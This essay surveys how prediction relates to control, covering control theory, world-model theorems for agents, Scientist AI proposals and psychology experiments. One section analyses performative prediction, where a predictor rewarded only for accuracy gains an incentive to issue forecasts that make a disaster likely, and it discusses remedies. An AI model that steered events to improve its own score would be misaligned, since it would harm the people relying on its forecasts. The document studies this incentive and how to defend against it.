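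Separation can hold in a wider sense when penalties aren't quadratic. If the pipes burst below zero, the controller needs an estimate of the chance of frost as well as the average temperature. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) explains that the estimator can then pass on a full probability distribution, which the controller can act on without loss. Whether this works depends mainly on what information the controller has when it acts. Even then, the best action may be one that improves later estimates.

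The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this dual control in 1960, because an action has to both steer the system and reveal how it works. Suppose a shower is ten degrees too cold and has an unmarked knob. Each notch changes the temperature by one degree, but either direction is equally likely to be the hotter one. If the penalty at each step is the squared error, leaving the knob alone adds 100 per step, and turning it *u* notches adds 100 + *u*² on average at the next step. Someone who looks only one step ahead will never touch the knob, and her total penalty over ten steps is 1,000. Someone who turns it one notch gets an average penalty of 101 for that step, learns which way is hotter, and then sets the temperature exactly, which keeps her average total at 101.

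The separation can also fail when two controllers share a task. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen constructed a counterexample to the belief that linear rules are always best for linear systems with bell-curve noise and quadratic penalties. In his example, two controllers try to bring a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 to zero. The first measures the number exactly, but any change it makes adds a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the change. The second can then change the number without penalty, but it measures the number through noise with a standard deviation of 1 and doesn't receive the first controller's measurement. The square of the final number is added to the penalty.

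If both controllers use linear rules, the lowest average cost is 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, the second can almost always tell which it is and cancel it, and the average cost falls to about 0.40. This often means moving the number further from zero, which makes it easier for the second controller to read. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, found variants in which nonlinear rules beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

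How often this matters depends on the costs. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, claim to have found exactly where linear rules stop being best. Their formula implies that linear rules would become optimal here only if the first controller's changes cost about a hundred times as much. They searched numerically at 192 settings and found nonlinear rules that did better at 39, all on the side of the boundary where the formula predicts them.

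A single agent with perfect memory doesn't have Witsenhausen's problem, because it always knows what it saw earlier. People forget, so they do have this problem. For example, someone might leave a letter on top of her car keys so that she'll notice it later even if she has forgotten about it.

### One capacity or several

Control seems to require at least exploration, planning and execution, and machines can have one without the others. A thermostat executes without exploring or planning. A chess program plans, but it has no need to explore the rules, and moving a piece takes no skill. AIXI with a paralysing initial belief plans perfectly given that belief but explores far too little. These differences come from the machines' design, so they don't show whether people who are good at one component tend to be good at the others.

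A single regret score doesn't show which component failed. Suppose the hospital wing opens 30 weeks later than it could have. If we could rerun the project and give the manager accurate facts about every contractor from the start, the delay might fall to 12 weeks. If we also gave her the best schedule, it might fall to 5. We could then attribute 18 weeks of the delay to exploration, 7 to planning and 5 to execution.

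But a better planner would have scheduled time to check the contractors, so some of the 18 weeks may be due to poor planning. In theory, planning can include all exploration, because an agent that calculates the value of every possible discovery, as the best solution to the shower problem requires, needs no separate curiosity. Such calculations are rarely feasible outside small examples, so in practice people and machines explore by rules of thumb, which can be good or bad regardless of how well the person or machine plans. Control is therefore best treated as one kind of success that depends on several partly separable skills.

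## Whether being good at one makes a mind good at the other

Control seems to depend on prediction in some tasks but not in others. A manager who doesn't know how long plaster takes to dry can't schedule the painters, so she probably couldn't keep opening hospital wings on time. But a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without any information about the weather, the walls or the boiler. Theorists have tried to prove when control requires a model of the world, and the answer depends heavily on how many different goals the controller must be able to reach.

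### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to show that good control requires a model is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). In their setting, a system's state varies at random, a regulator responds to it with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

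To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall. So a regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy never chooses at random between different outcomes. It may still choose at random between two actions with the same outcome, but dropping one of them would not raise the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators therefore responds to each state with one fixed action.

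The essay *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that gets the usual outcome in two of them and tosses a coin in the third produces that outcome five times in six, so the outcome's entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the action that gives the usual outcome, the entropy falls to zero.

Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule a model of the system because it assigns an action to every state. *good regulator theorem* (2021), a blog post, says reinforcement learning researchers would call such a rule a policy, and calls the theorem almost trivial. The rule can even assign the same action to every state. For example, a watchman whose only job is to keep a gate locked does the same thing whatever happens outside, so he succeeds without knowing anything about it. For this reason, Richens and colleagues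 reject the theorem as evidence of a world model.

The measure of success is also odd, because entropy depends on how consistent the outcomes are, not on which outcomes occur. A thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350 °F would count as a good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that the theorem leaves out some equally successful regulators, which they call unnecessarily complex.

They also focus on regulators that detect a disturbance directly, but a room thermostat measures only the temperature of the room. In the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, readers disagree about whether the theorem covers such devices. One argues that it can't, because the heating and the temperature affect each other, while others reply that the loop can be divided into time steps. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem applied either way, but that correcting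 errors was an inferior method, since the error has to happen first. In their example, if a cow's blood cools in an icy wind, a centre in its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat. But nerves in the skin usually detect the cold air earlier, and the cow starts to warm up before its blood has cooled.

The cow example supports the paper's title better than the theorem does. Acting before an error occurs requires something that works like a prediction, while correcting the error afterwards may not.

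Later work has tried to rescue the idea. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) redefines good regulation as making the system's output easier to compress, but concedes that a simple output can't in general prove that the regulator contains information about the world. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors change. For instance, an observer could interpret a thermostat's switch being on as a belief that the room is below 20 degrees.

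That theorem covers every good regulator in their setting, but the beliefs it attributes to a regulator depend partly on the observer, who chooses what counts as success, and they can be trivial. The watchman's would amount to "the world is in some state where a locked gate stays locked." Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why simple robots can do their jobs with no apparent model. Because the beliefs can be trivial, successful regulation doesn't guarantee useful predictions.

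### What an agent with many goals must know

A thermostat keeps doing one thing. Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know if it can reach many goals, including goals that take many steps. They make the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The environment is stationary, meaning that the probability of each result of an action doesn't change over time.
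- The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
- There are at least two actions, and the agent doesn't choose between them at random.
- A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number *n* is the goal's depth.
- On every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's failure rate relative to the best policy is at most *δ*.

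Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that for any *n* above 1, someone who knows only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door half the time, so *P* = 0.5, and that the agent has a failure rate of 0.1. If it can handle goals of up to 11 steps, the error is at most

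$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{10\times0.9}}\approx0.24$$

At 101 steps, the limit falls to 0.07, so the longer goals guarantee a fairly accurate idea of how the lever works, while the shorter ones guarantee only a rough idea. Long goals can even offset a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of up to 1,001 steps must also reveal the probability to within 0.07.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the lever opens the door 1 percent of the time, the error limit at 101 steps and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability being estimated. Such an agent's model may not show whether the door ever opens. This matters if the rare event is a disaster, though the theorem's assumptions exclude irreversible disasters.

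### Extracting the model with either-or goals

The proof works by giving the agent carefully chosen goals and watching its first action. Suppose an examiner wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. She lets the agent choose between pressing a red button and then getting at most *r* openings in ten pulls, or pressing a blue button and then getting more than *r*. The agent has to press a button before it pulls the lever, so a good agent presses the one for the likelier result.

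The examiner then repeats the question with different values of *r*. If the lever works 70 percent of the time, the chance of more than six openings is 65 percent, and the chance of more than seven is 38 percent. The agent therefore presses blue when *r* is 6 and red when *r* is 7. The switch is at the median number of openings, so the examiner can infer that the lever works about seven times in ten. More pulls give a finer estimate. A less reliable agent gives a rougher estimate because it may press the wrong button when the two chances are close.

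Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this procedure in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

However, Richens and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if an agent seeks only immediate outcomes, its policy puts no limits on any of the probabilities, even if it always acts perfectly. Suppose the agent has to switch on a light with one press of a button. Button A works 90 percent of the time and button B works 60 percent of the time, so it presses A. It would also press A if the figures were 2 percent and 1 percent. Its choice shows which button is better, but not how well either one works. To pursue longer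 goals, an agent has to compare combinations of events, which requires knowing how large the probabilities are.

These theorems are far stronger than Conant and Ashby's, because the model they extract predicts what follows from an action. But the either-or goals are close to prediction questions, since an agent that can choose correctly between "at most six" and "more than six" has in effect answered a question about probability. Richens and colleagues need the agent to succeed on only a small set of such goals, and they expect that other sets would work too. That is plausible, but a robot that cleans kitchens very well may never have to make such a choice, and the theorem doesn't establish what that robot must know.

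Richens and colleagues also say that they have proved only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model doesn't have to include every causal fact. If two gauges in a factory always move together, an agent might reach all its goals there without knowing which gauge drives the other. It would need that knowledge if someone moved it to a factory where one of the gauges was disconnected.

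### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions, that the agent never chooses at random and that it can see which state it is in. Randomness weakens the result, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The new theorem therefore requires a failure rate below one half. Its limit on the error is also looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.07 for *P* = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps.

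The result for hidden states is that an agent's choices must reveal how the environment works, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can reach one without knowing that it has. Because there is no time limit, the agent can do no better than press the right button first, which takes all the reasoning, and then act at random until the required events have happened.

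If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that always observes the same thing could succeed without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might also make the theorem false. Most real controllers have deadlines and measure their progress by what they can observe, so we can infer little about them from this part of the extension.

He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The examiner can ask the agent to choose between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. If it prefers two openings in a row to a single failure, then $P^2$ is at least $1-P$, so the lever must work at least about 62 percent of the time. By varying the lengths of the runs, she can narrow down the probability as far as she likes. This partly answers the worry about contrived goals, because an agent might well have to choose between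 a plan that needs two things to go right and one that needs something else to go wrong.

### Turning forecasts into actions

Going from prediction to control looks easier. If a predictor can estimate how likely a goal is after each available action, we can build an agent that works like AIXI. It takes the most promising action, observes the result and repeats. Anyone could use Ruth's forecasts this way to get to the airport. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes how an agent can also use such forecasts to practise on simulated experience and learn a policy, so that it doesn't have to search every time it acts.

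The simple procedure fails when there are too many actions to list. Suppose a vault displays a 600-digit number and opens for anyone who enters the two 300-digit prime numbers that multiply to give it. A predictor can quickly multiply any given pair and always say correctly whether it will open the vault. But there are about $10^{297}$ primes of that length. Some methods are faster than guessing, but no publicly known method could find the factors on today's computers, so the predictor still can't open the vault.

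The vault example doesn't prove that prediction and control differ, because nobody has proved that there is no fast way to find the numbers that open it. The example also depends on which questions the predictor can answer. If it could predict which numbers the vault's owner will enter tomorrow, those numbers could be used to open the vault. A predictor that did well on every possible question would also have to do well on "which action would work?", so it would already have done the controller's search. Prediction and control differ when a predictor can work out what an action will result in, but not which action will produce a given result.

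Searching also makes small forecasting errors matter more. Suppose a manager has 1,000 possible plans, only five of which would work, and software that is right 99 percent of the time about whether a plan will work. It will approve about five good plans and ten bad ones. If she picks one of the approved plans, it will fail about two times in three, because the approved plans include nearly all of the software's mistakes.

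Another method is to predict the action directly. Zhu points out that a policy, a forecast of an action's results and a guess about which action led to a known result can all be derived from the same joint distribution over actions and observations. A language model that learns to predict text written by people therefore learns something about how people act. A system that could predict a chess champion's next move could play like a champion without doing any search of its own.

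Predicting what people do is different from finding the best thing to do, though. Suppose 90 percent of drivers to the airport take the ring road and half of those arrive on time, while the other 10 percent take the tunnel and nine in ten of those arrive on time. Then 83 percent of the drivers who arrive on time took the ring road. A predictor trained on these drivers would correctly predict that a punctual driver took the ring road, although the tunnel is the better choice. To get good control from the predictor, someone has to ask which route gives the best chance of arriving on time.

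### Good directions from an incoherent map

A system can also predict well without the kind of model that planning requires. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained language models of the same general type as those behind chatbots on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn and usually found a valid route to the destination.

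The researchers then reconstructed the street map that the models' directions implied. It contained many streets that don't exist, some of which had impossible orientations or passed over other streets. Because of these mistakes, a model often couldn't find a new route when the researchers forced it off its chosen one. Detours at only about 1 percent of turns reduced one model's success rate from nearly 100 percent to about two thirds. A model trained on random wandering instead of efficient journeys coped better, probably because it had seen more unusual routes.

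These results are consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem. The models failed on many of the goals that a driver with a coherent map could reach, so the theorem doesn't imply that they have such a map. The results also show that a high score for predicting the next step is weak evidence of a coherent map, at least when the test questions resemble the training data.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues found a similar problem in physics. They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a strange law of gravitation that differed from Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

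Both studies used small models with narrow training data, so they don't show how coherent the maps of today's largest systems are. Richens and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from research that recovered the state of a board game from inside a model trained only on lists of moves. Predictive training sometimes produces a useful model of the world and sometimes a collection of shortcuts, and the only way to tell which is to test the system in unfamiliar situations.

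### A predictor with no goals

It might be possible to deliberately build a strong predictor that lacks control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes such a system, called "Scientist AI". One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. People could use it for research, or to estimate whether an action proposed by another AI system would cause harm.

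Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence wouldn't be trustworthy just because it predicts and doesn't steer. One reason is that good forecasts can require experiments. The other is that thinking has to be directed. A predictor with a hard question must decide what to work out first, which tools to use and when to give up on an approach, and they count these decisions as steering.

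The argument from experiments is easier to answer. People can carry out the experiments and give the predictor the results. The predictor can help choose the experiments by predicting how informative each would be. For example, if one theory implies that a liquid will turn blue and another implies that it will turn red, we can rule out at least one of them by looking at the liquid, but looking wouldn't help us choose between them if both implied blue. A predictor can calculate this without wanting anyone to do the experiment. Relying on people would be slow, however, and would tempt them to let the system run its own laboratory.

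Directed thought is harder to remove, because a predictor that can't choose its own line of reasoning will do badly on any question that requires a long search. But steering calculations towards an answer is much narrower than steering the world. A program that finds a route on a map chooses which roads to examine next, but it doesn't control the traffic. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that strong prediction requires some control, but their argument doesn't show that it requires control over anything outside the computer. We don't know whether training could confine a very capable system's steering to its own calculations, because nobody has built a system strong enough to settle the question.

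The predictor's users can supply the goal it lacks, for example by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to make them rich and then taking that action. This limits how much safety the design can provide by itself, but it also illustrates how separable the two capacities are.

Richens and colleagues suggest going in the opposite direction, from agent to model. They think developers may be able to train capable agents before anyone can build accurate models of the agents' surroundings. If so, researchers might extract a model from an agent by giving it either-or goals, then use the model to check whether the agent's plans are safe. The extraction method has so far worked only in small artificial environments.

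### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor can affect the world just by publishing probabilities. Suppose Ruth announces her forecast for the ring road on the radio, and drivers respond to it. If she says the chance of a jam is *p*, the actual chance becomes 0.9 − 0.8*p*. If she says 90 percent, so many people stay away that the chance falls to 18 percent, and if she says 10 percent, it rises to 82 percent. The only forecast that matches the actual chance is 50 percent, because 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. She can be perfectly calibrated only by forecasting 50 percent every day, however much she knows about traffic.

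Perdomo and colleagues call such forecasts performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and study when repeated retraining leads a predictor to a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it. More than one forecast can meet this condition. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing this month, but a forecast of 50 percent or more would make its customers withdraw their money and raise the chance to 98 percent. Forecasts of 10 percent and 98 percent would both be accurate.

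Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening if a predictor forecasts 10%, but a 98% chance if it forecasts 98%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first forecast and 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, for the second. A predictor that tries only to get a good score therefore has a reason to choose the forecast that makes the disaster likely. The guarantee that proper scoring rules reward honesty assumes that forecasts don't influence events. When they do, the same rules can reward a forecaster for making the world easier to predict, which is a form of control.

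As a remedy, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017 to hide some forecasts at random and score the predictor only on those. Since nobody sees them, the predictor can't improve its score by influencing anyone. But this trains it to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which may not be what the reader wants to know. Bengio and colleagues aim to remove the incentive to influence people by training their system to output the probabilities that follow from its theories and data, without rewarding it for how events turn out.

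A predictor is most likely to become a controller when it answers questions about people who listen to it. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse doesn't raise this problem, because it has no effect on the moon.

### Reducing the two to one

Some theorists think prediction and control are not separate parts of intelligence. One view is that intelligence is simply prediction. Chen (2026) compares six definitions in *On the universal definition of intelligence* and finds that this one explains a great deal and is practical to test. It covers much of what people call learning and understanding, and it can apply to both humans and machines.

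Chen doesn't think accurate prediction is enough for intelligence, because it doesn't explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This second ability is close to control. The vault example shows why something like it is necessary, unless "prediction" includes answering every question about which action would work. Under that broad definition, the difficult parts of control become difficult predictions.

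Silver and colleagues make the opposite reduction in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). They suggest that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and plan for the winter. On this view, prediction develops because it helps an agent get reward.

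Richens and colleagues' first theorem shows that agents that must handle many long goals can't avoid learning how their environment works, so for them, being good at control brings some skill at prediction. Their second theorem shows that this doesn't hold for all agents, because an agent can maximise immediate success without learning any of the probabilities of what its actions will lead to. As with universal intelligence, knowledge counts only as far as it earns reward, so two squirrels that collect the same number of nuts could score equally even if only one of them could predict the tides.

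Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, attempts to derive both capacities from a single quantity called free energy. For an observation *o* and hidden causes *s*, one way to write it is

$$F=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big]-\ln p(o)$$

Here *p* is the agent's model of what it will observe and what causes it, and *q* is its current belief about those causes. The first term measures how far this belief is from the one the agent should hold, given its model and the observation. The second is large when the observation is improbable under the model. An agent can lower the first term by updating its belief (perception) and the second by changing what it observes (action). When planning, it considers the free energy it expects in the future, which also gives it a reason to explore by taking actions that would reduce its uncertainty.

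Suppose a woman's model predicts that her body temperature will be close to 37 degrees, but she is getting cold. She can lower the free energy by putting on a coat. Free energy accounts for both her noticing the cold and her putting on the coat.

This works only because the model assigns a high probability to being warm. If she only forecast accurately, and knew that she would stay cold without a coat, being cold would not surprise her and she would have no reason to act. Explaining her behaviour requires including her goal in *p* as something she expects. Two people with the same knowledge of the weather but different preferred temperatures would each need a different *p*. So active inference can express prediction and control in one formula, but the formula still needs facts about the world and a separate choice of goal.

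Richens and colleagues note that theories like this usually assume that agents have world models, and they see their theorem as justifying that assumption for agents that are flexible enough. The theorem is evidence that good control at many tasks comes with knowledge, but not that control and knowledge always improve together. An agent could know far more than it can use, and a better search method could then improve its control without teaching it anything new about what its actions do.

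## Evidence on prediction and control in people

In theory, a mind could know far more about the world than it can use. To see how far this is true of people, psychologists have tested the same people on both prediction and control and compared the scores. They have also looked for cases where injury or training changed one ability but not the other.

### Exploring a system, then steering it

MicroDYN is a computer test of complex problem solving, which means dealing with an unfamiliar system that one can understand only by trying things out. Each item is a small artificial system with up to three inputs and up to three outputs. Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke (2011), in *Complex problem solving*, gave eight items to 222 university students. One of the items follows these equations, where *t* counts the rounds:

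$$X_{t+1}=1.33\,X_t+2A_t \qquad\qquad Y_{t+1}=Y_t+2C_t$$

A system has three inputs, *A*, *B* and *C*, and two outputs, *X* and *Y*. *B* has no effect. A student sees the current values and a slider for each input, running from −2 to 2, but not the equations. She has about three minutes to try different settings and draw arrows showing which variables affect which. If *X* starts at 9 and she sets *A* to 1 and the other inputs to 0, *X* rises to about 14. *A* accounts for 2 of the 5-point increase, and the other 3 come from *X* itself, which grows by a third every round. She may attribute the whole increase to *A*, but she can discover that *X* grows on its own by setting all the inputs back to zero and watching it continue to rise.

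The computer then shows her the correct diagram and gives her target values to reach within four rounds. The diagram doesn't show how large the effects are, which matters in this item because once *X* is above about 12, it grows by more than 4 per round, while the lowest setting of *A* reduces it by only 4.

Of the students, 21 percent drew this diagram correctly and 47 percent reached the targets. In another item, 7 percent drew the right diagram and 70 percent reached the targets. In a third, 83 percent drew the right diagram and 47 percent reached the targets. A student can fail the first phase and still pass the second because everyone sees the correct diagram before steering.

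The diagram tests knowledge of structure, which is close to the ability to predict but not the same. A student who draws an arrow from *X* to itself may not know whether *X* grows by a third or a tenth, and she can't forecast its next value without knowing the rate. Another student might forecast well by remembering what happened at each setting she tried, without working out the arrows.

### How closely the scores agree

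In the study by Wüstenberg and colleagues, a model with separate factors for diagrams and steering fitted the results better than a one-factor model. Scores on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test, correlated at 0.63 with the diagram factor and 0.56 with the steering factor. When the researchers let knowledge of the system influence steering in their model, reasoning had no significant direct effect on steering. They concluded that the better reasoners steered better because they had learned more beforehand. This is slightly puzzling because everyone had the correct diagram by then. Perhaps exploring also taught the students how large the effects were.

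In *A longitudinal study of higher-order thinking skills*, Greiff, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2015) gave MicroDYN to a much larger sample of Finnish pupils, aged about 15. Diagram and steering scores correlated at 0.56, or 0.84 with measurement error removed. Two factors again fitted better than one. If abilities follow the bell curve, a correlation of 0.84 means that about 18 percent of pairs of pupils would rank in opposite orders on the two scores, even without measurement error. Reasoning at age 12 predicted both scores about equally well, with standardised effects of 0.51 and 0.55.

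A study by Kröner, Plass and Leutner (2005) came closer to testing prediction. It asked people to forecast a system's next values, and then to choose inputs that would produce given values. According to Wüstenberg and colleagues, the two scores correlated at 0.77, but only at 0.37 after accounting for intelligence. The control test allowed only one round and no feedback, so it was almost the prediction test in reverse. In the second equation above, for example, working out what happens to *Y* if *C* is 1 takes the same arithmetic as working out which *C* would raise *Y* by 2. One would expect a high correlation between the scores, because the control test required little beyond prediction.

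### Whether small systems are complex enough

Joachim Funke helped to develop these small systems, but *When Less Is Less* (Funke, Fischer and Holt, 2017) argues that solving several simple problems doesn't measure the ability to solve complex ones. Nearly every MicroDYN item can be solved by changing one input at a time. Funke and colleagues point out that a business consultant can't restructure a company that way. In the data from Wüstenberg and colleagues, use of this strategy correlated at 0.97 with the diagram factor. Funke and colleagues suspect that the test measures a mixture of intelligence and knowledge of scientific method.

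An older alternative is the Tailorshop, in which a person runs a shirt company for twelve simulated months, hiring workers, buying machines and setting prices. It is more realistic but harder to score, because one good decision in the first month can improve the results of every later month. Its correlation with reasoning was 0.24 in one study that Funke and colleagues discuss and 0.86 in another, so it is not a settled standard either.

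In *Complex problem solving*, Schoppek and Fischer (2015) add that MicroDYN has few variables, no conflicting goals and runs too short for a system's own dynamics to develop fully. They regard complex problem solving as a collection of skills that need not go together. In *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks* (Schoppek and Fischer, 2017), they tested how much MicroDYN has in common with Dynamis2, a faster and more demanding task in which people adjust the doses of fictitious medicines to bring a patient's blood values to a target. The values change every second, whether or not anyone acts.

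Schoppek and Fischer studied 165 people, 83 of whom did both of two control tasks, MicroDYN and Dynamis2. MicroDYN scores explained 15.4 percent of the variance in Dynamis2 scores beyond what a test of reasoning with figures could explain. Practising MicroDYN improved performance on Dynamis2 about 40 percent as much as practising Dynamis2 itself. The researchers found no transfer in the other direction, but warn that their groups may have been too small to detect it. People seemed to carry over the habit of setting all the inputs to zero and watching what the system does by itself. The researchers found this only by searching the data afterwards, so it needs confirming.

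The 15.4 percent suggests that handling dynamic systems takes something that a matrix test doesn't measure, though a broader set of intelligence tests might. *Complex Problem Solving Beyond the Psychometric Approach* (Schoppek, Kluge and colleagues, 2018) describes research by Süß and Kretzschmar, who saw little reason to assume a separate problem-solving ability beyond reasoning and knowledge. A meta-analysis of 47 studies, cited in *Analysing Complex Problem-Solving Strategies from a Cognitive Perspective* (Wu and Molnár, 2022), found an average correlation of 0.43 between complex problem solving and intelligence. That correlation is low enough to allow for a separate ability, but measurement error is part of the reason it is low.

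In Dynamis2, knowledge of a system's structure correlated with success at steering it at only about 0.4. One participant's diagrams of the systems scored more than a standard deviation below average, but their steering scored 1.7 standard deviations above average. Others understood the systems well but steered them badly. Kessler, Proske and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models*, taught people to recognise causal patterns, such as feedback loops, in descriptions of everyday situations. Those who learned to do so were better than an untrained group at working out the structure of MicroDYN systems, but they were better at steering them only if they had also taken a tutorial on how such systems behave. Because the tutorial covered both what the systems would do and how to handle them, the experiment separates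 knowing a system's structure from controlling it more clearly than it separates predicting its behaviour from controlling it.

### The sugar factory

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent reported a sharper separation in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984). They asked people to manage a simulated sugar factory by choosing the number of workers each month, with the aim of keeping output at a target of 9,000 tons. If *W* is the workforce in hundreds and *P* the output in thousands of tons, then

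$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is −1, 0 or 1. The rule is hard to guess because last month's output counts against this month's. A manager who starts at 6,000 tons and keeps hiring 900 workers will get about 12,000 tons, then 6,000, then 12,000 again. To reach the target from 6,000 tons, she should hire 700 or 800.

With practice, people got better at controlling the factory but not at answering written questions about how it worked. Detailed verbal instructions improved their answers but not their control. On the face of it, this is a double dissociation between controlling a system and answering questions about it.

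Later researchers questioned whether the practised managers knew as little as they seemed to. In *Insight without Awareness* (1989), Stanley, Mathews and colleagues had people explain to a novice how to run such a system. The explanations eventually helped, but only well after the explainers' own performance had improved. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) noticed that good managers keep the factory near its target most of the time, so they see less of how it behaves elsewhere. This could explain why good managers sometimes answered the questions worse than bad ones.

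In *Role of Specific Instances in Controlling a Dynamic System* (1995), Dienes and Fahey proposed that people remember what worked in particular situations. A factory manager might know that 700 workers is a good choice after a month in which the factory produced 6,000 tons, without knowing any rule that connects the two numbers. She could run the factory this way, but she couldn't predict what would happen if she hired 200 workers.

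The sugar factory task therefore shows that people can control a system with limited predictive knowledge, rather than with none. Their knowledge covers only the situations they usually meet, and they may not be able to put it into words. This fits the theoretical result that an agent with one narrow goal need not learn much about its environment. If managers had to reach a different target each month, they would need broader knowledge, and their control of the factory would probably match their answers about it more closely.

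### Learning by predicting and learning by controlling

In *Prediction and Control in a Dynamic Environment*, Osman and Speekenbrink (2012) had some people learn to control an outcome by setting several cues, while others learned to predict it by watching the cues change. In their first experiment, with 60 people, the predictors did as well as the controllers on tests of control after a short familiarisation period. This suggests that prediction and control use some of the same knowledge, since practice at one should otherwise be poor preparation for the other.

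The editorial *Dynamics of decision-making* instead reports that people who had learned to control could transfer their knowledge to tests of prediction, "but not vice versa". The equal scores in the first experiment don't fit that summary, but they don't prove that the two kinds of learning are equivalent either. With 60 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the controllers.

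The result also depends on what the predictors observe. Observation shows them what would happen if they set the cues themselves, provided nothing hidden affects both the cues and the outcome. It can mislead them when something hidden affects both, as the severity of the illness did in the hospital example.

### Patients who know what to do and don't do it

The most striking separations come from people with frontal lobe damage. In *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (1985), Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, an accountant who lost parts of both frontal lobes in surgery for a brain tumour at 35. His IQ afterwards was above 120, but he went bankrupt after investing with a partner he had been warned about, lost one job after another because he was late and disorganised, and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner.

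Saver and Damasio (1991) later gave EVR tests of social problem solving, in which he had to think of responses to awkward situations and predict the consequences of an action. He did as well as healthy people or better. He could therefore predict well, at least in tests, even though he managed his own life disastrously.

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess sent three patients with head injuries to a shopping street with a few rules and a list of simple errands, such as buying a loaf of bread and finding out the price of tomatoes. All three scored well on tests of general ability. They understood the errands but did them inefficiently and broke rules. On a similar desk test, which gave them fifteen minutes to divide among six simple tasks, they tended to spend too long on one task and neglect the others. Shallice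 and Burgess ruled out poor motivation and ordinary forgetting. They suggested that the patients failed to reactivate an intention when nothing around them prompted them to act on it.

A simpler explanation is that the patients were less intelligent than their IQs implied. IQ tests include vocabulary and general knowledge, which often survive brain damage. In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) tested three frontal patients with high IQs on unfamiliar reasoning problems, and all three scored at least 20 points below their IQs. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (1996), Duncan and his colleagues reported that frontal patients, and healthy people with low scores for fluid intelligence, sometimes repeated a rule correctly but did not act on it. So failing to act on a rule one knows may also depend partly on *g*.

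In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), Roca, Parr and colleagues tested how far loss of fluid intelligence explains the deficits of frontal patients. They compared patients with healthy people of equal fluid intelligence. The patients showed no deficit on some standard tests, including one of sorting cards by a rule that changes. But they did worse on the Hotel task, in which a person has fifteen minutes to make a start on five office jobs, each too long to finish. Loss of fluid intelligence therefore explains many frontal deficits, but apparently not the inability to divide one's time among several goals, which is much the same problem that Shallice and Burgess's patients had.

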